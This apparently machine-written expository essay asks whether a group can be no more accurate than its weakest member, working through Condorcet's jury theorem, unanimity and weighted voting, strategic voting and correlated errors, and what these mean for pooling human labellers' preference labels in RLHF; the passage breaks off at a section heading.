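# Whether group decisions are bounded by their weakest member's competence, and what this means for pooled human labellers

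## The claim that a group is no better than its weakest member

The weakest-member bound is the claim that a group deciding together can be right no more often than its least competent member would be alone. Most people know it from the joke that a committee's IQ is that of its dumbest member divided by the number of members. Social psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1890s, and the question now matters in practice to artificial intelligence developers, who train models on judgements pooled from many people.

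Nobody knows who made up the joke. The earliest printed version in Barry Popik's online history of the phrase, *The IQ of a committee is equal to the IQ of the dumbest member*, dates from 1980, when P. T. DeLassus wrote in the magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly* about overhearing a young man recite it at a hotel in Newark, Ohio. DeLassus added that an elected official's IQ is that of the dumbest voter divided by the number of votes received. In 1986 an Illinois newspaper editorial applied the formula to mobs, as does Terry Pratchett's *Maskerade*. By 1989 Paul Dickson had printed it in a book of maxims as "Carlisle's Rule", though nobody has identified Carlisle.

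In *The Devil's Dictionary*, Bierce (1911) defined a multitude as no wiser than its most foolish member unless it obeys its wisest, a condition that later versions of the claim drop. He argued that if equally wise people became wiser than any one of them by meeting, the extra wisdom would have to come from nowhere, as if a mountain range could be higher than its mountains. Bierce overlooked that people's mistakes can cancel out when they vote, even if nobody gets any wiser.

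The joke takes the lowest IQ in the group and divides it by the number of members. By that formula, a committee of four people with IQs of 100 would have an IQ of 25, which nobody believes. The serious part is the claim that a group does no better than its weakest member. Dividing only lowers the figure further, so any group that does better than its weakest member refutes the whole formula.

In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) came close to testing this claim literally. They combined individuals' answers to a standard IQ questionnaire, both by simple majority vote and with a statistical model, and scored the combined answers on the same scale as a person's. The score rose quickly with crowd size and then levelled off. Small homogeneous crowds scored significantly above even their most intelligent member. This is evidence against the claim for pooled answers, but it doesn't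 show what happens when people discuss the questions together, because the researchers combined the answers themselves.

### Weakest, average and best

A testable version needs a better unit than IQ, because committees mostly face particular questions. Let a member's *competence* be the probability that this member, deciding alone, gives the correct answer to a question of the kind at hand. Let *group accuracy* be the probability that the group's final decision is correct. For members with competences p₁ to pₙ, the weakest-member bound is then:

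group accuracy ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Competence belongs to a person and a kind of question together. The weakest member on medical questions may be the strongest on legal ones.

People often confuse comparing a group with its weakest member and comparing it with its average or best member. Suppose three members are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time alone, and the group is right 65% of the time. The group is more accurate than its weakest member, so the claim is false in this case. But the group would have done better by picking one member at random to decide. As Feld and Grofman point out in their work on adding members to voting groups, this gives an accuracy equal to the members' average competence, here 70%. Letting the most accurate member decide would have been better still, provided the group knew who that was. Beating the weakest member is therefore a low standard, since picking a member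 at random meets it whenever the members differ in competence.

Organisational psychologists use two standards higher than beating the weakest member. A group shows weak synergy if it beats its average member and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of AI language models for strong synergy, and measures a team's shortfall as a fraction of its best member's performance. If a team is right 60% of the time, its best member 80% and its worst 40%, the team falls short by a quarter on this measure but still beats its weakest member by 20 percentage points. Evidence that groups underuse their experts is common, and people easily mistake it for evidence that groups do no better than their weakest members.

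A group's performance can depend on its weakest member without being capped at that member's level. Meslec, Aggarwal and Curseu (2016), in *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, studied 30 student groups at a Dutch university. Each student first took a 36-item test of reading mental states from photographs of people's eyes. A group's lowest individual score had a correlation of 0.52 with its performance on a separate battery of tasks, compared with 0.48 for the mean score and 0.41 for the highest. With only 30 groups, those figures are too close to rank confidently, but the weakest member clearly mattered. Yet when the groups discussed the same photographs and answered together, they averaged 29.25 correct, while their best members had averaged 25.29 alone and their weakest 19.51. Having already seen the photographs may have helped the groups a little, but is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly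 ten points over their weakest members.

### Steiner's types of group task

The psychologist Ivan Steiner worked out when each comparison is the natural one. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), he sorted tasks by how members' contributions combine, a scheme textbooks still use. The examples below come from the textbook chapter *Group Performance* (opentextbc.ca) and from Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*.

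| Type of task | How contributions combine | Example | What the group can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Sum | A tug of war | More than the best member |
| Compensatory | Average | A class estimating the room's temperature | Usually better than most members |
| Disjunctive | Maximum | Solving a puzzle | As good as the best member |
| Conjunctive | Minimum | Roped climbers crossing an overhang | As good as the weakest member |

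The last column gives what Steiner called potential productivity, which is what the group would achieve if it used its members perfectly. Real groups tend to fall short. Jorgensen's (1973) dissertation, *Group size*, quotes Steiner's formula that actual productivity equals potential productivity minus the losses due to faulty process. Those losses include poor coordination and reduced effort. Later psychologists added a term for gains, because people sometimes work harder around others.

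The weakest-member bound is true by definition only for conjunctive tasks. The climbers succeed as a party only if everyone gets past the overhang, so the party can never succeed when its weakest climber fails. This holds however their failures are related. Usually the party does worse than its weakest climber. If ten climbers each have a 90% chance and fail independently, all ten get past only about 35% of the time. The joke's division by the number of members is therefore partly right here, and Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck make the related point that a larger group is more likely to contain somebody very weak. They also describe how the party can do better than its weakest member could alone, if the strong climbers can go ahead, fix ropes and help the others over.

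The definitions of the other three types do not limit the group to its weakest member's performance. A tug-of-war team adds the weakest member's pull to everyone else's. An averaged temperature guess can never be further from the truth than the worst single guess, and it is often much closer, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low.

In theory, groups have the most to gain on disjunctive tasks. If each member has an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 75% for two people and 87.5% for three. With twenty people it is nearly certain, so adding another hardly matters. But someone also has to recognise the right answer. The textbook's example is a man who buys a horse for $50, sells it for $60, buys it back for $70 and sells it again for $80, making $20 in total. In one study, only 80% of the groups in which somebody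 raised the correct answer adopted it.

A committee's work does not by itself determine which of Steiner's types applies. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply Steiner's scheme to teams of AI models and state that the type describes the rule for combining contributions, and that the same task can come under different rules. Steiner had a further category, discretionary tasks, for cases where the group picks its own rule, as most committees do.

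Fortuna and Bertalanič's own results show how much the rule for combining answers can matter. They gave grade-school mathematics problems to 13 small language models, in teams of up to thirty copies of the same model, and asked for the answer before any reasoning. A single copy was right 34.3% of the time. In teams of thirty, at least one copy was right on 54.4% of the problems. When they took the most common answer instead, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points between teams of two and teams of thirty. A rule requiring all thirty copies to be right could not have scored above 34.3%.

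A committee's choice of rule can put it in the same position as the climbers. If every member holds a veto, a good proposal passes only when every member sees that it is good, so the group approves good proposals no more reliably than its worst judge does. It does not follow that the group is also bad at stopping bad proposals.

### Why the claim matters for training AI models

A language model that has only learned to predict text will reproduce whatever its training data contained, including the harmful parts. Developers correct this largely with human judgements, and the dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets it out in four steps:

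1. People rank different outputs of the model. Some papers call these people annotators or raters; here they are *labellers*. In the simplest case a labeller sees two outputs and picks the better one, and that choice is a *preference label*.
2. If several labellers judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority rule.
3. The developer uses the results to train a *reward model*, a second model that can give any output a score.
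4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the preference labels directly, which leaves the problem of combining labels where it was.

If the weakest-member bound held at the second step, the combined labels would be no more accurate than the worst labeller's. A reward model trained on those labels would inherit that labeller's limits, and the language model would then be trained to score well on it. Hiring more labellers could not improve the labels and might make them worse, since any new recruit could be less accurate than the current worst. The sensible policy would be to rely on one excellent judge. If the bound fails, a developer may be able to get good labels from many mediocre judges, who are far easier to hire.

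All this assumes that a preference label can be correct or incorrect, and Coyne's paper warns against assuming this too quickly. Sometimes labellers stand in for the system's designers, and a label is right if the designers would have agreed with it. Sometimes labellers supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an output is true or what a community finds offensive. But labellers may also have a say of their own, as representatives of the public. Their choice then helps to settle the matter, and there is no outside standard that makes it right or wrong. Competence as defined above makes sense only in the first two cases.

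### What decides the answer

When a question has a correct answer, three things determine whether a group does better than its weakest member. One is the decision rule, as the examples of the climbers and the veto show. Under majority rule, the others can outvote a lone bad judge. The jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about independent votes, builds on this fact.

A group's accuracy also depends on whether its members share their errors. Pooling votes corrects mistakes only if people make them on different questions. If three labellers all believe the same fluent, confident falsehood, the second and third votes repeat the first labeller's mistake, and the tally looks like strong agreement.

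A group's decision also depends on what its members can convey to each other. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment in which the psychologist Paul Torrance gave problems to three-man American air crews. When the pilot had the right solution before the discussion, the crew failed to adopt it about one time in ten. When the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it, the crew failed to adopt it a third of the time. How far a correct member can show the others that an answer is right, which psychologists call demonstrability, also varies a great deal from one kind of question to another. Unlike these crews, labellers usually judge alone and never see each other's reasons, so one who has spotted an error can't point it out to the rest.

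## Independent votes under majority, unanimity and weighted rules

Groups are easiest to analyse when their members vote without consulting each other and one member's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. This independence lets us calculate exactly how each voting rule affects group accuracy. Real groups seldom meet this condition, and the next section deals with shared errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

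The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. According to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983), Siméon Poisson used similar mathematics to study jury verdicts in 1837, but scholars then forgot the subject until Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958.

Suppose an odd number n of members choose between two answers, one of them correct. The members vote independently, the majority wins, and everyone has the same competence p, whichever answer happens to be the correct one. Condorcet's theorem then covers three cases:

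- If p is above 1/2 (but below 1), a group of three or more is more accurate than any one member. Its accuracy rises with every pair of members added and approaches 1.
- If p is exactly 1/2, group accuracy stays at 1/2.
- If p is below 1/2 (but above 0), a group of three or more is less accurate than any one member, and its accuracy falls towards 0 as it grows.

The effect is large even in small groups, as these figures from O'Leary (2013), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, show:

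| Members | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.500 | 0.784 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.500 | 0.837 | 0.991 |
| 9 | 0.099 | 0.500 | 0.901 | 0.999 |

To see where the gain comes from, add two members to a group of 2k+1. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing vote is as close as possible. If k of the old members are right, one short of a majority, two correct newcomers turn a wrong decision into a right one. If k+1 are right, two mistaken newcomers do the reverse. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

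change in group accuracy = C(2k+1, k) × [p(1−p)]^(k+1) × (2p−1)

where C(2k+1, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of 2k+1. Only the last factor can be negative, so the newcomers help when p is above 1/2 and do harm when it is below. Since a group of one has accuracy p, every larger odd group must have more than p in the first case and less in the second. The limits follow from the law of large numbers: in a very large group the share of correct votes settles close to p, so the majority is almost surely right if p is above 1/2 and almost surely wrong if it is below.

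### Majority rule and the weakest member

Members of real groups differ in competence, so the theorem doesn't yet settle whether the group beats its weakest member. Two more steps do.

Under majority rule, group accuracy never falls when one member improves. That member's vote matters only when the others split evenly. Let q be the probability of an even split, and r the probability that a majority of the others vote correctly. Group accuracy is then r + q × pᵢ, where pᵢ is the member's competence, so it cannot fall as pᵢ rises.

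By the first step, lowering every member's competence to that of the weakest cannot make the group more accurate. By the jury theorem, the resulting group of equals is more accurate than the weakest member if that member's competence is strictly between 1/2 and 1. The original group is at least as accurate as the group of equals. So under majority rule, an odd group of three or more independent members who are all better than chance is more accurate than its weakest member, unless that member is never wrong. The weakest-member bound is therefore false.

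Feld and Grofman prove the stronger result that, if nobody is worse than chance, majority accuracy is at least as high as both the average and the median competence of the members. The proof for the average starts with equally competent members and shifts competence from one member to another, keeping the average fixed. Each shift reduces the chance that both members are right and the chance that both are wrong by the same amount. Two right votes can correct the result when the other members are one vote short of a correct majority, while two wrong votes can overturn a bare correct majority among the others. When everyone is at least as good as a coin toss, that bare majority is at least as likely as falling one vote short, so the shift doesn't lower majority accuracy.

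Below 1/2 the argument runs backwards. Three independent members who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which is lower than the competence of any of them. The weakest-member bound holds here, and adding more members of the same kind makes things worse. This is possible because people can be worse than chance without being foolish. Feld and Grofman point out that nearly every true/false exam has questions that some people are more likely to get wrong than right. A question with a tempting wrong answer can do this to a whole group at once.

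In a group of three independent members, majority rule beats the weakest member if one member is better than chance and neither of the others is certain to be wrong. Suppose the weakest has competence p and the strongest has competence x. Even if the third is no better than the weakest, group accuracy is p + 2p(1−p)(x−1/2), which exceeds p whenever x is above 1/2. The same is not guaranteed in larger groups. With four members at 0.4 and one at 0.6, the majority is right only 38.7% of the time, which is below the weakest member's 40%.

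### Average competence

Boland, and separately Owen, Grofman and Feld, proved in 1989 that if votes are independent and average competence stays above some fixed level greater than 1/2, majority accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. This holds however unevenly competence is distributed, even if some members are worse than chance. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) reviews a later refinement, which shows that accuracy still approaches 1 if the average falls towards 1/2 as the group grows, as long as its margin over 1/2 shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

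In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the members' average competence is above 1/2, and right more often than wrong when the average is below 1/2. Three members with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, yet Grofman and colleagues calculate a majority accuracy of 0.482, because the two weak members are both wrong slightly more than half the time and then outvote the member who never errs. Competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average only 0.48 but give a majority accuracy of 0.518. Such reversals happen only when the average is close to 1/2, between about 0.471 and 0.529.

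A theorem that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1956 shows that, for a fixed average competence of at least 1/2 + 1/(2n), a majority vote of n members is least accurate when they are all equally competent. Three members at 0.7 are right 78.4% of the time, while members at 1, 1 and 0.1, with the same average, are always right. Arrhenius and Markström state the result for any average above 1/2, which is slightly too broad. A group with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28 averages 0.52 but is right less often than three members at 0.52. They are right to warn against reading the theorem as an argument for diversity. If the average is fixed, making some members worse means making others better, and the better members raise the group's accuracy.

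### One expert and two weaker members

Consider a group with competences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, an expert with two colleagues who are only slightly better than chance. Under majority rule:

- Both colleagues are right 36% of the time, and the group is then right whatever the expert thinks.
- Both are wrong 16% of the time, and the group is then wrong.
- They disagree the other 48% of the time, and the expert's vote decides.

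The majority is right when both colleagues are right (0.36) or when they split and the expert is right (0.48 × 0.9), so group accuracy is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.792. This is well above the weakest member's 0.6 and above the average of 0.7, but below the expert's 0.9. The colleagues outvote a correct expert in 14.4% of cases and a mistaken one in only 3.6%.

If the best member has a smaller lead, majority rule can be more accurate than any single member. For example, when three members have accuracies of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, their majority vote is right 71.9% of the time.

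Adding more weak members to the expert's group hardly helps at first. With four colleagues at 0.6, accuracy slips further, to 0.786, and with six it recovers only to 0.793. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) describes this pattern in its survey of the literature. If newcomers are much less competent than the existing members, accuracy can drop before the extra votes start to raise it, so in some settings a committee has a best size. Still, about forty independent members at 0.6 can together match a single expert at 0.9.

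O'Leary reports thresholds that Howard Margolis worked out in 1976 for adding a weaker class of members to a stronger one. If the existing members have a competence of 0.9, newcomers above about 0.82 improve the majority vote however many of them join. For existing members at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the thresholds are 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55. Newcomers below the threshold but above 1/2 help only in large numbers. O'Leary estimates that a group of 30 members at 0.7 would need several hundred newcomers at 0.51 to improve, but this is far too low, as a normal approximation gives more than 10,000.

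All this ignores the cost of adding members. If the budget is fixed, more members means less time for each. Arrhenius and Markström consider people who start at chance and improve steadily as they study a question. If the available time would bring one person to 0.8 accuracy, splitting it among three people brings each only to 0.6, and their majority is right 64.8% of the time. In this model, one person is more accurate than the three until there is enough time for all three to become perfect. Three people do better only if each learns more than twice as fast in a group as alone.

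### Unanimity

Under the unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if every member accepts it. Suppose three members vote independently and judge correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whether the proposal is good or bad. A good proposal then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324, and a bad one with probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016. The group rejects about two thirds of good proposals but almost never approves a bad one.

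The low approval rate is an example of the limit described earlier, that a group with vetoes approves good proposals no more often than its weakest member does. The limit holds whether or not votes are independent, because the group approves only proposals that its weakest member accepts. If votes are independent, the approval rate is the product of the members' competences, so each additional imperfect member lowers it further.

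When every member has a veto, one objection stops a proposal, so the group rejects at least as many bad proposals as its best member would alone. In Steiner's terms, approving good proposals is then a conjunctive task, which every member must get right, and rejecting bad ones is a disjunctive task, which needs only one correct member.

Whether a committee with vetoes is more accurate overall than its weakest member depends on what share of the proposals are good. If half are good, the example group is right 65.4% of the time, above its weakest member's 60%. If more than about 58% are good, the group's accuracy falls below 60% and the weakest-member bound holds.

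Groups of equals do worse under this rule. Baharad, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2018), in *Variable Competence and Collective Performance*, give the accuracy of n equal members when half of all proposals are good:

group accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × [pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ]

Suppose a group accepts a case only if every member votes to accept it, and half of all cases should be accepted. If each member is independently right with probability p, a group of two is also right with probability p. When p is between 1/2 and 1, each further member lowers the group's accuracy, which approaches 1/2 in a very large group because the group rejects almost everything. Three members who are each right 60% of the time are right 57.6% of the time under unanimity, compared with 64.8% under majority rule.

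Baharad and colleagues use this model to ask whether a group should add an incompetent voter, meaning one no better than a coin toss, or lose a competent one. Under unanimity, losing the competent voter is always the better choice. For example, four members who are each right 80% of the time are together right 70.4% of the time. If one leaves, the group's accuracy rises to 75.2% because one fewer member can veto. If a coin-tosser joins instead, it falls to 60.2% because the newcomer blocks half of the good proposals that would otherwise have passed.

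Majority rule reverses the ranking. Baharad and colleagues compare adding two coin-tossers with losing two competent members, using pairs to keep the number of voters odd. When five members are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. Losing two of them lowers this to 89.6%, while adding two coin-tossers lowers it to 90.4%. The coin-tossers' votes often cancel out, and all five competent members still vote.

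Baharad and colleagues also ask whether a strong recruit can make up for a coin-tosser. A recruit as good as the existing members is enough under majority rule, but even a perfect recruit often isn't enough under unanimity, because the recruit can't override the coin-tosser's vetoes of good proposals. A perfect recruit would stop every bad proposal, but a group in which several members can veto already stops nearly all of them.

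### Strategic voting under unanimity

So far we have assumed that every member votes for whatever seems right to them. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that under unanimity a rational juror may vote against their own judgment, even if all the jurors want the correct verdict.

Their argument starts from the fact that, under unanimity, a juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. Suppose each of twelve jurors privately reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start. If the other eleven vote sincerely and all vote to convict, the odds of guilt are 4¹¹ to 1. A twelfth juror who reads the evidence as pointing to innocence should divide those odds by 4, which still leaves more than a million to one. The juror therefore does better to ignore the private reading and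 vote to convict, since the vote affects the verdict only in this situation.

If everyone reasoned this way, everyone would convict regardless of the evidence, and a unanimous vote would carry no information. In the stable outcome, jurors who read the evidence as pointing to guilt vote to convict, and those who read it as pointing to innocence convict with a probability that makes them indifferent between the two votes.

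The effect can be calculated for three members who are each right 60% of the time, judge proposals of which half are good, and regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the stable outcome, a member who thinks a proposal is bad still accepts it about a third of the time. The group then approves 39% of good proposals, up from 21.6% under sincere voting, but also 21% of bad ones, up from 6.4%. As the group grows, these rates tend towards 44% and 30%. This matches two of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's conclusions about juries, that unanimity can produce high rates of both kinds of error and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

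Strategic voting thus removes much of unanimity's protection against bad proposals. But in the three-member example it slightly raises the group's overall accuracy, from 57.6% to 58.9%, which is still below the 60% that each member would achieve alone.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) objects that the model leaves out two features of real juries: a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal, and jurors talk before they vote. If acquittal also needs unanimity, a juror's vote can matter when everyone else wants to acquit, which counteracts the temptation to convict. If jurors share their readings of the evidence beforehand, a juror learns nothing new from being the last holdout. The 1997 working paper of the same title identifies conditions under which sincere voting is stable in each case, and shows that unanimity then produces fewer errors than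 any other voting rule.

Laboratory evidence supports the claim that people tend to vote strategically. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people in a jury-like situation, varying the voting rule and whether members could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fitted the strategic model well, but the groups' verdicts departed from its predictions, so it would be unwise to rely on the model's exact error rates.

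### Log-odds weights

Equal votes waste information when some members are better than others. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show how to use it best when errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each member's vote should have a log-odds weight:

weight = log(p/(1−p))

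The formula follows from Bayes' rule. When a member of competence p votes for an answer, the vote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by p/(1−p). If votes are independent, their factors multiply, and the most accurate decision is the answer with the better odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up the weights, log(p/(1−p)), on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

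In the example, the expert's vote has odds of 9 and each colleague's has odds of 1.5. Two colleagues who agree have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so if both oppose the expert, the expert is still right four times out of five. The best rule is therefore to always follow the expert, which gives an accuracy of 0.9. Adding colleagues with an accuracy of 0.6 makes no difference until there are six in total. Six colleagues can outvote the expert if they all disagree with the expert, but this is so rare that accuracy rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

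An optimally weighted vote is at least as accurate as the group's best member, because one possible weighting gives that member all the weight.

Under a weighted rule, weaker members can make a group more accurate than its best member. Shapley and Grofman give an example with two experts who are each right with probability 0.9 and three other members who are each right with probability 0.6. Following one expert gives an accuracy of 0.9, and simple majority gives 0.877. If each vote is weighted by the log-odds that the member is right, the experts decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. This raises the group's accuracy to 0.927.

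Suppose two equally competent people join a 0.9 expert. Under majority rule, they help if they correct the expert more often than they wrongly overrule the expert. If each has competence x, the condition is

0.1 × x² > 0.9 × (1−x)²

Under majority rule, two colleagues of accuracy x improve on an expert of accuracy 0.9 only if x/(1−x) exceeds 3, which means x must exceed 0.75. With two colleagues at 0.8 the group reaches 0.928, and with two at 0.7 it drops to 0.868. The weighted rule has the same threshold, because two votes with odds of 3 exactly balance one vote with odds of 9. Below 0.75, adding the colleagues makes the group less accurate than the expert under majority rule, but under the weighted rule the expert outvotes them and the group's accuracy stays at 0.9.

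Small changes in competence can therefore change who controls the decision. In another of Shapley and Grofman's groups, with competences 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the best member should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule. The other two members' log-odds weights stay the same, because each member's weight depends only on their own competence. A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

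The guarantee depends on knowing each member's competence, and Feld and Grofman note that groups often don't know it. Suppose whoever sets the weights believes that one of the 0.6 members in the example is right 95% of the time. That member's weight then exceeds the other two members' weights combined, so the member decides every question and group accuracy falls to 0.6, the level of the weakest member. Equal votes would have given 0.792. A later section covers how to estimate labellers' competence from their labels.

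### Questions with many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, a member who is right less than half the time may still be useful. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the jury theorem to quantities and grades, which have a natural order. In their version, the group adopts the median answer. Their opening example is Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a country fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

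Their theorem requires each member to have a less than even chance of guessing too low, and a less than even chance of guessing too high. If members also judge independently and are equally able, the probability that the median is exactly right never falls as the group grows, and it approaches 1. The median can be too high only if a majority of members guess too high, and by the jury theorem such a majority becomes increasingly unlikely as the group grows. The same goes for guesses that are too low.

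If three people are each right 40% of the time on a yes/no question, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. If they are instead grading an essay, and each is too harsh 30% of the time and too generous 30% of the time, their median grade is exactly right 56.8% of the time. It is too harsh 21.6% of the time and too generous equally often. Each person is right equally often in both cases, but the median grade is right more often than the majority vote because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

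The condition requires each member to have some chance of being exactly right, because otherwise both chances could not exceed one half. The theorem therefore suits grades and rounded figures better than quantities measured to many decimal places. When abilities differ, it is enough for the two chances to exceed one half on average. Dietrich and List then guarantee only that accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows, so a particular extra member could still lower it.

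The median also limits the damage that one very bad judge can do. A single guess of a million pounds would have added more than 1,000 pounds to the average of Galton's 800 guesses but would barely have moved the median.

### Somewhat random voters

When votes are independent and competences are fixed, replacing members with more competent ones never makes a group less accurate. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) describe an apparent exception in which a group of somewhat random voters does better than a group of fully rational ones.

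Huang and colleagues assume that each expert privately sees some evidence and then chooses by quantal response, a model in which people usually pick the option that looks better but make more mistakes when the options look close. In their example, two kinds of adviser predict whether a stock will rise or fall. Mia always recommends whatever her evidence favours, while John leans the same way but sometimes recommends the opposite. The paper scores advice from −1 to 1; converted to percentages, its scores mean that Mia is right 75% of the time and John about 71%. Even the best way of combining several Mias' advice is still right only 75% of the time, while a team of Johns can reach about 75.5%.

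The evidence is either weak or strong, and both kinds favour selling. Every Mia therefore always says "sell", so asking a second one adds nothing. John says "buy" about 27% of the time when his evidence is weak and less than 1% when it is strong. Only weak evidence ever comes before a rise, so a "buy" from John is a sign that the stock may go up. The figures in the example imply that he says "buy" about 27% of the time before a rise and 14% before a fall. Someone who knew these rates and could ask enough Johns would be right almost every time.

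This does not contradict the earlier proof, because that proof assumes members are equally reliable whichever answer is correct. Mia's 75% accuracy is an average of 100% when the stock falls and 0% when it rises. All the Mias are wrong on the same occasions, so pooling their votes can't correct their errors.

In this example simple majority rule would not help the Johns much, because most of them say "sell" even before a rise. But Huang and colleagues prove that for every group of three or more there are other situations in which somewhat random voters under majority rule beat fully rational ones under the best possible rule. They also show that if the experts are random enough, majority rule has the smallest worst-case loss for someone who doesn't know what evidence the experts have.

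One experiment tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. The model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. The lowest temperature was the most accurate when the model answered each question once, but higher temperatures did better when the most common of three or five answers was used. At the lowest temperature the model tends to repeat its answer, mistakes included, so asking again adds little. Some randomness makes each answer slightly less accurate, but it also makes the answers less likely to all be wrong together.

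## Votes that share the same errors

Most of the calculations so far assume that members make mistakes independently. In practice, people learn from the same sources and fall for the same tempting answers. When errors are correlated, the members' competences determine only a wide range for the accuracy of a majority vote. If three members are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote can be right anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time.

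### The best and worst majorities of three

Suppose three members each have competence p, and their errors can depend on each other in any way. Let M be the probability that the majority is right. The members cast 3p correct votes per question on average, and M depends on how those votes are distributed across the questions.

The group needs at least two correct votes to get a question right, so 2M cannot exceed 3p. M is therefore at most 3p/2, or 1 if that is smaller. When p is at most 2/3, a group reaches 3p/2 if exactly two members are right on every question the group gets right and none are right on the rest.

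The group's accuracy M reaches its lower limit when as many correct votes as possible are wasted. A question that the group gets right has at most three correct votes, and a question that it gets wrong has at most one. The average number of correct votes per question, 3p, therefore cannot exceed 3M + (1−M), which gives M ≥ (3p−1)/2, or 0 if that is larger.

With ten questions and p = 0.6, this arrangement reaches the upper limit:

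| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Member B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 6 |
| Member C | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 6 |
| Majority | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 9 |

And this one reaches the lower limit:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total right |
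|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Member B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 6 |
| Member C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Majority | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | 4 |

Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, call these the pattern of success and the pattern of failure. They studied classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, but the arithmetic is the same for people. The pattern of failure could arise in a committee of specialists. Everyone gets the four easy questions right, but on each of the others only one member knows the answer and is outvoted two to one.

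All three members in the second table are better than chance, yet the group is less accurate than any of them. The earlier proof that a majority beats its weakest member therefore needs independence. Without it, a group whose members are all better than chance may be no more accurate than its weakest member, so the weakest-member bound may hold.

The same counting works for any odd number of members n. The majority's accuracy must lie between (2np−n+1)/(n+1) and 2np/(n+1), again within 0 and 1. For a very large group with p = 0.6, the range is about 20% to 100%. In a group of three, the majority can be wrong at most one and a half times as often as a member, and in any larger group, less than twice as often.

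*Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, an earlier paper by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, lists all 28 essentially different ways in which three classifiers can each get six questions out of ten right. The majority beat the 64.8% expected of independent members in 12 of them, matched a single member in 11 and did worse than a single member in 5. With a hundred questions there are 36,151 arrangements, and the majority beats independent members in 41% of them and does worse than a single member in 31%. These figures count possible arrangements, and nobody knows how often each one occurs in practice. In *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) consider the helpful kind, in which members tend to err on different questions, very unlikely in real classification problems.

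The list also shows that correlations between pairs of members are not enough to predict a group's accuracy. In the pattern of failure, the majority gets four questions right. It gets eight right in an arrangement where all three members are right on two questions, each pair is right on two more, and nobody is right on the last two. Yet any two members agree on the same number of questions in both arrangements.

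### Why adding members stops helping

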